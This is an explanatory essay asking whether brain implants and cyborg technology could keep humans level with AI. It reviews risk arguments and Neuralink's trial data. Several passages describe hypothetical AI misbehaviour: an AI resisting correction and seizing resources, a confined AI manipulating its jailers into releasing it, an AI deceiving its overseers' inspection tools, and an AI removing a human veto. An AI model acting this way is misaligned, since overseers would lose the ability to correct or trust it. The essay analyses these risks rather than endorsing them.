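# Human augmentation as a response to AI risk: whether implants, prostheses and cyborg technology could keep pace with machine intelligence

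## What human augmentation is and why it is proposed as an answer to AI risk

Human augmentation is the use of technology to raise a person's abilities above what that person, or people in general, could do without it. Examples include a powered frame around the legs, an implant in the brain, and a headset that picks up brain activity through the skull. Most work in the field is unrelated to artificial intelligence. Since the early 1990s, however, some scientists, writers and company founders have proposed augmentation as an answer to AI risk, the danger that AI systems will outgrow human control and do harm on a very large scale. They reason that if the danger comes from a gap between what machines and people can do, raising human ability should narrow the gap. Some proposals go further and would join people to the machines so closely that the two would no longer be rivals.

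"Keeping up with AI" can mean at least four different things, and a device that helps with one may not help with another. What augmentation has to achieve depends first on which danger it is meant to address.

### The danger

The worry is about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, which can happen without malice. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys the arguments for concern and the proposed remedies. It focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of fields, including unfamiliar ones. The paper describes a slow and a sudden route by which AGI could gain dangerous power. In the slow route, employers hand work to machines that do it more cheaply, faster and with fewer errors. The machines then take over decisions too,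 and eventually nobody can easily remove them, whether or not they still obey. In the sudden route, someone finds a way to run AGI on far less hardware, or AGIs design ever faster hardware, or they cross a threshold past which they can rapidly improve their own software. Copying a finished system costs little, so even an expensive first AGI could spread quickly.

The survey gives two reasons to doubt that a powerful machine's goals would be good. First, human values are complicated, and no moral theory so far captures them in a form that a machine could safely carry out. A machine told to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible might alter people's brains so that they want things that are easy to supply. Second, intelligence does not guarantee good goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, including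 goals that people would find worthless.

Many different goals lead to the same kind of trouble. Suppose one AI system aims to cure a disease, another to win at chess and a third to prove theorems. Each can pursue its goal better with more computing power and money. If someone switches a system off or gives it a new goal, one fewer capable agent is working towards the old one. A system that plans well therefore has a reason to gather resources and resist correction, whatever its ultimate goal. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, and Bostrom developed this argument. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude from it that such systems would tend to copy themselves, break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The argument depends on the system pursuing its goal efficiently and understanding its situation, and Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that the right design might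 work around part of the tendency.

A misaligned AI system that is weaker than its operators is a nuisance, and they can turn it off. The danger depends on how far the system's abilities exceed theirs. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge illustrated this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) with a prisoner locked in a house, with only a narrow data link to the jailers. The prisoner thinks a million times faster than the jailers, so ten years of planning fit into about five minutes of their time. Vinge argues that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. He considers this the mild case, since the prisoner only thinks faster. A mind of a better kind would be harder to confine because it could have insights that speed alone does not produce, just as a dog's mind would not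 arrive at human insight even after a thousand years of running at high speed. An AI system far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work is usually called a superintelligence.

Even a small gap between human and machine intelligence can matter. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an AGI that thought twice as fast as any person would, other things being equal, win every intellectual contest with a time limit, and that AGIs no cleverer than people could still gain the upper hand through easy copying and better coordination. A gap can be in speed, numbers, coordination or quality of thought, and an implant that improves one person's thinking does not change the numbers.

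All of this is reasoning about what capable planners would do, and both texts are older than the AI systems now in use. Sotala and Yampolskiy concede that experts have a terrible record of predicting when AGI will come. They argue for acting anyway, because anyone who wants to ignore the problem must be confident of at least one of four claims: that AGI is very remote, that it carries no major risk, that no useful work can start yet, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter. The case for augmentation as a remedy depends on some version of this argument, which its proponents have generally accepted.

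### Devices, and the line between restoring and adding

Augmentation hardware falls into several types. A prosthesis replaces a missing or failed part of the body, and an exoskeleton is a wearable frame, usually with motors, that adds strength or support. Sensory implants deliver signals to the nerves or brain areas that serve a sense, such as the cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve. Brain implants record the activity of nerve cells, stimulate them, or do both. Non-invasive interfaces record or stimulate brain activity from outside the skull, for instance with electrodes on the scalp. They don't require surgery, but their signals are less precise.

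A brain-computer interface (BCI) is any device, whether an implant or a headset, that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. Two properties of a BCI recur in arguments about AI: read access, the ability to record brain activity, and write access, the ability to change that activity by stimulation. A cyborg is a person with technical parts connected to the body so closely that they work as part of it.

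Nearly all current implants aim to restore an ability that injury or illness took away. The best-known recent case is Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016. Vance recounts in *The Merge*, a magazine profile, that a swimming accident left Arbaugh paralysed from the neck down, so he worked a screen with a stick held in his mouth. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a disc of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that plans and directs movement. The electrodes read the activity of nearby neurons, and the device sends his intentions wirelessly to a computer, so he can move a cursor by thinking of where it should go. That lets him browse, send messages, shop and play video games.

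This is a large change for Arbaugh, but an uninjured person can do each of these things with a hand and a mouse. Vance calls him the closest thing there is to a cyborg, which is fair on the definition above, but a person can be a cyborg without being augmented. An implant restores function if the patient can do more than he could before the operation, but it augments him only if he can do more than a healthy person with an ordinary keyboard, screen and phone, which is a much higher standard.

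In June 2021, Musk promised that Neuralink's first product would let a paralysed person use a smartphone by thought faster than other people can with their thumbs, according to *Киборги уже существуют* ("Cyborgs Already Exist"), a collection of his statements in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Matching the speed of thumbs would restore a lost ability, while exceeding it would count as augmentation, at least for that task. In a 2024 interview in the same collection, Musk presents the repair of damaged neurons as the groundwork for everything later, much as a writer has to learn the alphabet before producing *The Lord of the Rings*.

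That may be right, but success in the first stage is weak evidence about the second. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a crude direct link of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, but that a fast connection working in addition to the brain's existing pathways was a vastly harder problem. A restorative device can often use a channel that the brain already has and injury has cut off, while a device that adds a new channel has no existing one to use.

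Writers often discuss two other routes to greater human ability under the heading of human augmentation. Genetic enhancement would change human DNA to produce more able people. Mind uploading would transfer the information in a brain to a computer, which would then run the mind without the body. Neither connects a living person to a device, so evidence or praise for either one does not automatically apply to implants.

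### From space travel to the control problem

Clynes and Kline (1960), in *Cyborgs and Space*, proposed the word "cyborg" for astronauts whose bodies would carry devices that adjusted their internal functions to conditions in space. The idea had no connection to AI. They compared an astronaut carrying an artificial atmosphere to a fish that takes a little water along when it goes to live on land, and argued that it makes more sense to alter the fish. Their main example was a small pump under the skin that releases a drug slowly over months. Engineers had already implanted such pumps in rats. If the pump also had a blood pressure sensor and a target value, the difference between the measured and target pressure could control the dose, creating a control loop that runs beside the body's own.

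Later writers applied to AI the same idea of adapting people to a hostile environment that will not adapt to them, but their purpose was nearly the reverse. Clynes and Kline wanted machinery that worked below consciousness, so that an astronaut would not become "a slave to the machine" by constantly checking dials and could spend the time exploring and thinking. In the AI proposals, the machinery would take part in the thinking. The question of who should control the machinery had already come up in 1960. Because an astronaut having a psychotic episode might refuse medication, Clynes and Kline recommended that a crewmate, or someone on Earth, be able to trigger the injection remotely.

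Vinge connected the idea with machine intelligence. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and described intelligence amplification, or IA, as a route to it alongside the usual one of AI. He defined IA broadly, counting any improvement in people's ability to get or communicate information as some gain over natural intelligence. He suggested that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He recommended many projects, including direct links to the brain, but most needed no surgery. Examples were chess tournaments for teams of humans and programs, and decision-support software in which the user and the program guide each other.

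Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was "a much easier road" to superhuman ability than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in the human brain, and that building on something that works should be easier than working out how it works and then making another. He had also hoped that IA would be safer, but he gave up that hope by the end of the essay. One early reader pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have made humans treat competition as deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might even be gentler than an amplified human. He said only that the IA proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options.

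Stephen Hawking brought the idea to newspaper readers in September 2001, in a garbled form. After the German magazine *Focus* interviewed him, the press reported that he wanted to engineer human genes to stay ahead of computers. The Independent added that computers could instead be wired to the brain so that they stay tools under human control. About two weeks later, *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) circulated the wording that Hawking had since supplied to the website KurzweilAI.net. In this version, genetic engineering is slow because a change takes about 18 years to show its effect, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. The urgent task is to develop direct connections to the brain, "so that computers can add to human intelligence". An IT World Canada report had already carried the remark about 18 years, which supports the correction.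 Adding to human intelligence is a different goal from keeping computers under human control, and achieving either one does not guarantee the other.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied before the correction came out, so much of his answer was about genetics. Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, agreed that people should connect their brains to computers, preferably with nanobots, microscopic robots that would communicate wirelessly with neurons and make surgery unnecessary. He thought even this would keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until about the middle of the century, because a hybrid brain would eventually be almost entirely non-biological. Admirers of the idea often leave out this limit. The prospect did not alarm him, since he regarded AI as an outgrowth of human intelligence, and he disagreed with Hawking that people should try to avoid it.

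The engineer Kevin Warwick, nicknamed Captain Cyborg, studied direct interfaces between computers and the human nervous system (Archives of IT, *Professor Kevin Warwick*, interview, 2019). He saw cyborg technology as a way to enhance people and doubted that uploading would be of much use. He also suggested that cyborgs might come to hold "cyborg values" different from ordinary human ones.

Musk explicitly tied the brain link to AI safety at the World Government Summit in Dubai in 2017. According to the Russian text in Kommersant, he said that biological and digital intelligence would probably merge more closely, and that this was mainly a matter of the speed of the connection, especially out of the brain. He said a fast enough link would help bring about a symbiosis, and might also solve the control problem and the problem of what use people will be. The control problem is the difficulty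 of keeping a system more capable than its operators doing what they want. In the passage Kommersant printed, he explains how a faster link would help bring about symbiosis, but not how symbiosis would solve the control problem.

In *The Merge*, published the same year, OpenAI head Sam Altman treats superhuman AI as certain to arrive unless humanity destroys itself first, and calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He reasons that humans and AI would be two species that both want to be dominant, and only one can be. Otherwise, he suggests in a passage reproduced in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, humans would serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a larger one, and then fade out. The Truthdig critic replies that a merge would also mean the disappearance of humanity. Others are more sympathetic to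 the idea. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, expects an accelerated fusion of people and machines to be one of the breakthroughs that humans will need to keep their grip on the world.

Altman defines a merge very loosely. He writes that it could mean electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. A merge in this sense does not require an implant, and it is hard to see what observation would show that one had failed.

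### What the main survey concluded

Sotala and Yampolskiy gave the idea its fullest treatment in the academic literature on AI risk, in their section "Enhance human capabilities". They argue that gains in AGI capability would in principle not be a problem if humans could improve themselves to the same level.

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether a brain or a machine is easier to improve. The survey reports an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, who says it is much easier to work out the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers, while keeping it alive and healthy. This contradicts Vinge's view that augmentation is the easier road. Sotala and Yampolskiy respond with another analogy: someone who knows no architecture but needs a sturdy house may do better to copy an existing one than to design a new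 one. They are discussing uploading, and the analogy fits uploading best because it copies an existing brain, whereas an implant has to work inside a living one.

They also ask what would remain of the person. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, argued that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a hybrid would be negligible, making the hybrid an ordinary AGI with a human attached. According to the survey, this depends on how the hybrid is built. An extension with the same architecture as the brain, integrated gradually, might leave its owner recognisably human with the same values, while a link to programs quite unlike a brain might not. Bostrom worried that people might hand over one skill after another to non-conscious modules until they no longer experienced anything, and that those who did so would outcompete those who declined.

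This survey offers less support for brain implants than readers might think, because its guarded support for enhancement is mostly for uploading. Its introduction lists "merging with machines" among the most promising proposals for the medium term, but the section on enhancement concludes that uploading is the best option, partly because people whose brains were still partly biological would be limited by the speed of the biological part. Uploading might buy time, but AGIs would probably overtake uploads eventually, and research on uploading might produce AGI first. The paper's conclusion says that enhancement, like regulation, could "somewhat reduce" the risk, and names research into safe AGI as the primary solution.

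### Four jobs and their tests

The texts differ on whether augmentation is feasible and on what job the augmented person would do. Between them they describe four jobs, each with its own standard of success.

| Job | The proposal succeeds if | Where the job appears |
|---|---|---|
| Compete with AI | augmented people match the best AI of the same date on the tasks that decide who holds power | Hawking's corrected statement; Kurzweil, for some decades |
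| Supervise AI | the person notices harmful behaviour and stops it in time, even when the AI conceals it | Hawking as paraphrased in The Independent |
| Merge with AI | person and AI act as one system, and that system still pursues the person's aims | Altman; Musk, who hopes that control will follow |
| Solve the safety problem | safety research speeds up more than the research that makes AI stronger | hopes for cognitive enhancement in the survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy |

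Competing is the most demanding of these, because AI systems keep improving. Augmented people could far exceed their former selves and still lose ground if AI improved by more. niplav's forum essay *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, which collects arguments on both sides, gives the example of a BCI that makes a person twice as effective, an advantage that is gone once the AI has become twice as capable. Many people would also have to keep up, not just one. A single augmented person who matched an AI would do little for everybody else, who would then face two kinds of superior, as Vinge's early reader saw.

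A supervisor can be less capable than the system being supervised, just as an inspector who could never design a bridge may still find a crack in one. But supervision requires time and an accurate view of what the system is doing. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the 2010 stock market "flash crash", to which rapid automated trading contributed, as a case where systems did damage before a human could react. They also describe missile-defence systems that give the operator only a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. A brain-computer interface (BCI) might help with speed. niplav suggests that a connected person could follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and pick out undesirable thoughts, including attempts to hide information. niplav also warns that an AI that understood human psychology and knew its supervisor's inspection tools could arrange its own internals so that the tools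 displayed something manipulative, such as signs that it was suffering from its confinement. Any test of augmented supervision therefore has to include systems that are trying to get past the supervisor, because success at catching honest mistakes would not show that the supervisor could catch deception.

Merging is the hardest job to test because its advocates have said the least about what it is. Musk has described AI as a "tertiary layer" of the mind that would feel like part of oneself. niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or AI safety, could find no clear account of how merging would work or why it would make AI safe, so reconstructed three versions. In the first, the person supplies values. The AI presents possible outcomes, the BCI registers how desirable the person finds each one, and the AI looks for ways to achieve those the person likes most. In the second, the person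 supplies thinking, for example by doing the long-term planning, where misaligned plans are most likely to form, while the machine handles the short term. In the third, the person can override what the AI does.

The objection to the third version applies the argument about resisting correction to the partnership itself. If the AI's goals differ from the person's, the person's veto is an obstacle to those goals, and the AI has a reason to get rid of it. niplav concludes that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned or does not single-mindedly maximise anything. This strong conclusion depends on the essay's stated assumption that the AI is a maximiser, and the objection is much less convincing for a system with weaker or more limited goals. Whether or not the AI is a maximiser, observers learn which half of a combined system (a person and an AI joined by an interface and acting together)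 is in charge mainly when the two halves disagree.

The fourth job is research, so the augmented person does not have to do anything at the moment an AI acts. They help find a way to build safe AI, and ordinary people can then live with the result. Greater intelligence alone is not enough for this job, because the people who build more powerful AI can buy the same implant.

Writers on BCIs in AI-safety forums often use another division, into enhancement, merge and alignment aid, which niplav credits to a 2021 post by a writer called Robbo. It sorts proposals by what the interface contributes, while the four jobs sort them by what the person must accomplish. "Merge" is the same in both. "Enhancement" covers both competing with AI and doing safety research, which need separate tests because a researcher might make the decisive discovery while being far slower than any AI, and a population that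 kept level with AI might never solve the safety problem. "Alignment aid" overlaps with supervision but also includes a use that the four jobs leave out, in which recordings from many brains might give an AI system more information from which to learn human values. The person then only supplies data, so the test is whether the AI learns those values better than it would from what people say and do.

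Arbaugh's implant can fail a test of competition completely and still let him pass a modest test of supervision. Suppose that he plays chess on his laptop against a modern chess program. The implant lets him move the pieces without the mouth stick, but the moves come from the same brain as before, so he will lose just as he would have with a mouse in his hand. Now suppose that a slow-moving AI agent asks for his approval before each purchase it makes on his behalf. The implant lets him refuse with one click. He passes the test of supervision if he can tell a bad purchase from a good one and the agent has no way around his refusal, but neither condition depends on the implant.

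## How to measure the connection between brain and machine

Arbaugh's click goes through four stages. Electrodes record the electrical activity of nerve cells, a chip picks out their pulses, software works out which movement he is attempting, and the computer moves the cursor or presses the button. People who hope to keep up with AI by using implants assume that better electrodes will let them convey much more through the computer. Researchers can test this assumption by measuring an implant's output in bits per second, the same unit they use for typing, speech and reading.

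### From electrode to command

The 64 threads in Arbaugh's motor cortex go a few millimetres deep and carry 16 electrodes each, for a total of 1,024, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. Each electrode picks up a constantly changing voltage. When a nearby neuron fires, the voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second, which is called a spike. The rest of the signal is mostly noise and the blurred activity of more distant cells, so the chip filters it and registers a spike whenever the voltage crosses a set threshold. The result is a count of spikes per electrode for every few hundredths of a second.

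The next stage is the decoder, the software (usually a neural network) that turns recorded brain activity into commands or words. To train it, engineers ask the participant to attempt a known movement, such as pushing a cursor towards a dot on the left, while the implant records. The network learns which pattern of counts matches each attempted movement. It then computes the most likely movement from the counts alone, many times a second. The patterns drift as electrodes shift and cells stop firing, so participants must recalibrate the decoder regularly.

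Typing works in a similar way. Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts* describes a trial of the BrainGate research implant in which two participants attempted 30 different finger movements and the decoder matched each one to a key on a virtual keyboard. A language model, a program that predicts likely text, then corrected letters that did not fit.

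Each stage discards data. A chip that samples each of 1,024 electrodes 20,000 times a second, at 10 bits per reading, produces about 200 million bits per second, while the resulting cursor commands carry about ten. People call both numbers "bandwidth", and much of the optimism about implants comes from confusing them. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes three quantities: how many signals a device can record, how many brain states the software can tell apart, and how much the person can select, confirm and express. Recording many more signals may add little to how much the person can communicate.

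The implant maker Paradromics, for instance, reports a benchmark of more than 200 bits per second for its Connexus device, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. The bit rate measures how much information the device collects, not how much a user could convey. The company rightly notes that two systems can achieve the same number of words per minute in trials even if one responds at once and the other only after a pause long enough to ruin a conversation.

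A connection between brain and machine can need a precise sensor even when its output rate is low. Matt Angle of Paradromics compares an implant to a police speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he warns by the same reasoning against expecting much from a cheap headband that records through the scalp. His argument is sound, although his company sells the expensive alternative.

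### Why writing to the brain is harder than reading from it

Stimulation sends information in the reverse direction, from computer to brain. A computer converts information, such as a camera image, into a pattern of electrical pulses. Electrodes deliver the pulses, nearby neurons fire, and the brain then has to interpret the resulting activity.

Stimulating the brain is harder than recording from it. A recording electrode can pick up the spikes of a single cell, but a pulse of current activates whatever cells and fibres lie around the electrode, including cells with different roles. Training is also harder, because engineers have to rely on the person to report what the stimulation felt like, and nobody has a list of which pattern produces which experience. Engineers who build a decoder know which movement they asked for and can see on the screen when the software gets it wrong. They can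 also retrain a bad decoder overnight, but a brain that can't interpret a new signal has to learn at its own pace, if it learns at all.

The record with vision is discouraging. In some forms of blindness, the light-sensitive cells of the retina die but the optic nerve survives, so several companies implanted electrodes in the eye to stimulate the surviving cells with signals from a camera. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that after decades of this work, all the implanted patients remain legally blind, and the main companies have gone out of business and left their hardware in people's eyes. Neuralink's Blindsight implant would bypass the eye and stimulate the visual cortex directly. Musk said the first human implantation would happen by the end of 2025. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* reports that by about November 2026 no patient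 had received the implant, and the company had published results only from monkeys. The cochlear implant, the most successful device for sending signals into the nervous system, stimulates a nerve that already carries sound.

People who hope to keep up with AI usually want to write skills and other things more ambitious than flashes of light into the brain. Jiang gives the example of copying the pattern of activity in one pianist's cortex into another person. The pattern would have to fit the second person's hands, muscles, hearing, past experience and way of correcting mistakes. Much of the skill lies in that fit, which people acquire by making errors and sensing them. Jiang thinks stimulation may speed up practice, but foresees no direct upload of a skill that uses the body. Jiang leaves open whether engineers could write purely factual knowledge. Experimental memory implants are meant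 only to help the brain store what the senses already bring in.

### Bits per second: the formula and a worked example

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such questions can pick out one item from about a million, so naming that item conveys 20 bits.

Most tests of cursor control use a grid. The computer lights up one square, the participant moves the cursor there and clicks, and another square lights up. A common formula for the score is:

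information rate = log2(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) / seconds

N is the number of squares. The formula comes from keyboards with a delete key. The subtraction assumes that each mistake takes one more selection to undo, and N − 1 is the number of useful choices, excluding the delete key.

On a 35 by 35 grid, which has 1,225 squares, a participant might make 50 correct and 2 wrong selections in 60 seconds. Each correct selection is worth about 10.26 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 1,224. The net score is 48 selections, or 0.8 per second. Multiplying 10.26 bits by 0.8 gives about 8.2 bits per second.

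The score depends heavily on the grid. The same 48 net selections on a keyboard of 36 keys would give only 4.1 bits per second, because each choice rules out fewer alternatives. A finer grid scores higher because its smaller squares are harder to hit. The computer chooses the target in a grid test, so the test measures how precisely participants can steer and doesn't require them to decide anything.

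To compare an implant with speech or typing, researchers have to convert words into bits, which means assuming how much information a word contains. Zheng and Meister count five characters to a word and about one bit to a character. Each letter would carry 4.7 bits if all 26 were equally likely, but English is so predictable that a reader can guess most letters from the ones before. Zheng and Meister cite a 2023 speech decoder that reached up to 62 words per minute, which converts to 62 × 5 × 1 / 60, or about 5.2 bits per second. *The transmission sense of information* (2008) uses 4.5 letters to a word and 1.3 bits to a letter, which would raise the result to 6.0. The low value per character limits how much software can raise the score, because letters that a language model could have guessed add almost nothing. The conversion ignores mistakes, so it needs the word error rate (the share of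 words that come out wrong) beside it.

The participant in the worked example scored 8.2 bits per second on the grid. If each selection typed one letter, the same 48 net selections would make fewer than ten words in a minute, or 0.8 bits per second of English. A real on-screen keyboard has larger keys and would be faster. The grid score looks close to the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister calculate for an expert typist, but that typist produces 120 words a minute. Headlines that set cursor scores beside typing speeds therefore mix two different measures.

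### Neuralink's trial record, 2024 to 2026

In his first research session Arbaugh scored 4.6 bits per second on the grid, which was a world record for a brain implant according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024). He later reached 8.0, against about 10 for the company's engineers with a mouse. But in the weeks after the operation a number of threads slipped out of his brain, and his daily best fell to about 2. Popular Science, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the loss at around 870 of the 1,024 electrodes. Neuralink changed the recording software to make more use of the combined activity of many neurons, and improved the decoder and the on-screen controls. His scores climbed back to about 8. By July 2024 he had reached 9.51 with 15 per cent of the electrodes active, according to the fan site ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*

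This recovery counts against the idea that more electrodes mean more communication. With better software, Arbaugh beat his own record on a damaged implant with about 150 working electrodes, doing better than he had with the full set in the first weeks.

For its second patient, a man it calls Alex, Neuralink took steps to reduce brain movement during surgery and to narrow the gap between the implant and the brain. A second *PRIME Study Progress Update* reported no slipped threads afterwards. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that Musk nevertheless estimated that only about 400 of Alex's electrodes were giving signals. Alex beat the best score of any rival implant on his first day and used computer-aided design software on his second.

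The number of Neuralink participants rose from three at the start of 2025 to 12 that September and 21 by 28 January 2026. That was still the latest published count at the end of October 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*. In July 2024 Musk had forecast a thousand by 2026. Neuralink says the signal was better in 18 of the 20 participants who followed Arbaugh, and that the implant has caused no serious harm. Several participants have scored 8 to 10 bits per second, the range the company gives for uninjured people using a mouse. One of them, Nick, passed 10 in his first week.

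In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second (reported by iXBT, a Russian technology site) and claimed that this exceeds what most people without a motor impairment achieve. If the claim is right, Neuralink has passed the test of augmentation for one narrow task. The record is only about a tenth higher than what its engineers managed with a mouse in 2024. It is also the best run of the best participant, and Neuralink measured it itself.

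The same announcement also reports shorter calibration times, a less striking result that may matter more to users. Neuralink trained a general model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, over 9,000 of them from its first participant, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. For some participants, this cut calibration from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. In one experiment, engineers moved a model from one participant to another, changed only 1 per cent of it, and still improved on the second person's existing decoder. Needing less calibration makes an implant a much better prosthesis, but it doesn't make the user faster than a person with a mouse.

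### Typing and speech through an implant

The BrainGate trial gives the clearest recent result for text because it reports errors as well as speed. One participant had advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, and the other had a spinal cord injury. They needed as few as 30 sentences to calibrate the system and used it at home. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that the faster participant reached 22 words per minute with a word error rate of 1.6 per cent. According to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, this was the participant with the spinal injury, who could still speak. That participant could therefore have dictated the same text several times faster. The participant with ALS typed more slowly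 but had far more to gain from the system, because they could not speak.

Neuralink reports up to 40 words per minute with a similar method, in which participants imagine moving one of ten fingers. Neuralink's goal in VOICE, a separate trial for people who can't speak, is 140 words per minute, the speed of conversation, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). In late 2026 engineers tested new functions with one participant at home. He phoned his wife in a synthetic voice and gave orders to an agent run by Grok, the AI system of Musk's company xAI. The software also detected when he wanted to speak, which had previously required a physical button. These functions are prototypes, and Neuralink has not published their speed, accuracy or reliability, according to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026).

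The participant in the Grok test gives the agent instructions in words, as anyone with a keyboard does. The implant changes only how he enters them, so the test is less of a merge than it may sound.

The table converts these results at five characters per word and one bit per character, and adds ordinary human activities for comparison. The figures for listening and reading come from Zheng and Meister.

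| Activity | Speed | Bits per second | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting decoder (2021) | 90 characters/min | 1.5 | measured in a trial |
| BrainGate finger typing (2026) | up to 22 words/min, 1.6% word error | 1.8 | measured in a trial |
| Neuralink finger typing (2026) | up to 40 words/min | 3.3 | company figure |
| Speech decoder (2023) | up to 62 words/min | 5.2 | measured in a trial |
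| Neuralink's goal for speech | 140 words/min | 11.7 | target |
| Expert typing on a keyboard | 120 words/min | 10 | measured |
| Speaking to an audience | 160 words/min | 13 | recommended pace |
| Listening to English | – | 13 | estimate |
| Reading English | – | 28–45 | estimate |

An implant that decoded speech perfectly would transmit about as much information as a voice. That would be an enormous gain for someone who has lost the ability to speak, but everyone else can already send as much by talking into a microphone.

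People read silently, rehearse arguments and prepare words they then decide not to say. Jiang points out that a speech decoder has to separate all this from what the user wants to send. The more unspoken language the implant reads, the more the user has to check and approve, which takes time.

### The estimate of ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that a limit on human performance caps the figures in the table. They collected measurements of human performance from most of a century and found that almost all are near 10 bits per second. They calculate each rate from the number of different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key.

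Their best evidence comes from tasks that separate perceiving from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube for a few seconds, put on a blindfold and solve the cube from memory. The cube has about 2 to the power of 65 possible arrangements, and in one record attempt the competitor studied it for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second for perception alone. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and the record holder for memorising binary digits took in about 5. Speedcubers spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, whereas they should be able to study it much faster than they turn it if slow fingers were the bottleneck.

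Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about 100 million times as much information as a person acts on, and they have no explanation for the gap. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, which is as much as a whole person acts on.

Elon Musk has said that people have a "bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes connected them, so he could use a telephone instead. They call his belief that the mind holds far more than the mouth can express "the Musk illusion". People could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as if all of them were already under way, although they can only do them one at a time.

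The first of several sound objections is that ten bits per second is a loose figure. Their own table puts reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, object recognition at 30 to 50, and speech in 17 languages at 39. The speech figure is three times the 13 they calculate from speaking pace, probably because the two methods account for different amounts of a language's predictability. Angle, who accepts the general finding, prefers "10 to 50". That range leaves room for communication a few times faster than typing, but not thousands of times faster.

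The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei thinks the case for conscious tasks is "airtight" but says that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025)). In Angle's example, describing the posture of 14 groups of joints, with ten positions each and ten updates a second, takes about 465 bits per second. A person who controlled a robot body through an implant might use rates of that order. Whether such control would help anyone supervise an AI system or do safety research is much less clear, because the output of that work is mostly decisions and sentences.

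Jiang raises the objection that matters most for Musk's claim. All existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that an implant could tap. Jiang thinks the size of this stream is an open empirical question but doubts that it is huge. The argument for this doubt is suggestive, though far from a measurement. Mammal brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their electrical rhythms run at similar speeds, possibly because brains had to stay in step with muscles whose basic chemistry hardly changed. On this view, a mind that ran a thousand times faster than its body would need a timing system that never evolved.

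Nobody knows why the limit exists. Zheng and Meister told The Transmitter that the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in decisions, has about a billion neurons and that no useful theory explains why it needs them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering" may be able to bypass the limit. He is right to say "may", because without an explanation we know only that the limit has held so far.

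### Musk's forecast, and the case for screens and keyboards

In August 2024 Musk predicted that Neuralink would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit within five years, faster than anyone could type or speak (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*). Arbaugh's best score at the time was 9.51 bits per second. More than two years later the record is 11.32, which is 19 per cent higher. A megabit per second would be about 88,000 times the current record.

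The slow rise doesn't prove that Zheng and Meister are right, because the grid test itself limits the rate. Participants have to notice each new target before moving towards it, and no implant helps them notice it sooner. A fair test of Musk's claim that output is the main limit would let participants compose their own messages. The claim would have strong support if somebody with an implant could send such messages at several times the speed of speech, with few errors, and confirm afterwards that the text was what they meant. No result so far comes close to that, and all the text systems in the table are slower than a good typist.

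There is also everyday evidence against the claim. Speaking is faster than typing, and dictation software is cheap, yet people who write for a living still mostly type, probably because they spend most of their time working out what to say. An implant that put their sentences on the screen faster would not speed up that thinking.

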